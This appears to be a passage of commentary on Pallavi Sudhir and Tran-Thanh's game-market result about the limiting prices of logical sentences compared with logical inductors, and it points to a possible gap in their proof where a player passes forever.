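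Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh state that the price of a sentence tends to $1 whenever some program can win the game for it against every other program. This would apply to the law discussed earlier, that a certain program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on every input, because the holder can run the program on any input the opponent names. A logical inductor's limiting price for that law must be below $1 if the axioms don't prove it.

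If the result holds, this advantage requires the limiting prices in the game market to break the laws of probability somewhere, because no computable method can become certain of every true law of this kind and also be coherent in the limit. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh accept that these prices would not form an ordinary probability distribution.

Their proof also seems to have a gap. A player may pass while its program works out a move, and the rules set no deadline, so an opponent who can't win could pass forever and the holder of a true sentence would never receive the dollar. A deadline might fix this, but programs that can't find their winning moves in time would then lose.

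The result doesn't cover the many sentences where no program can always win the game for either side. Their prices still converge, but Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh don't know what the limits mean.
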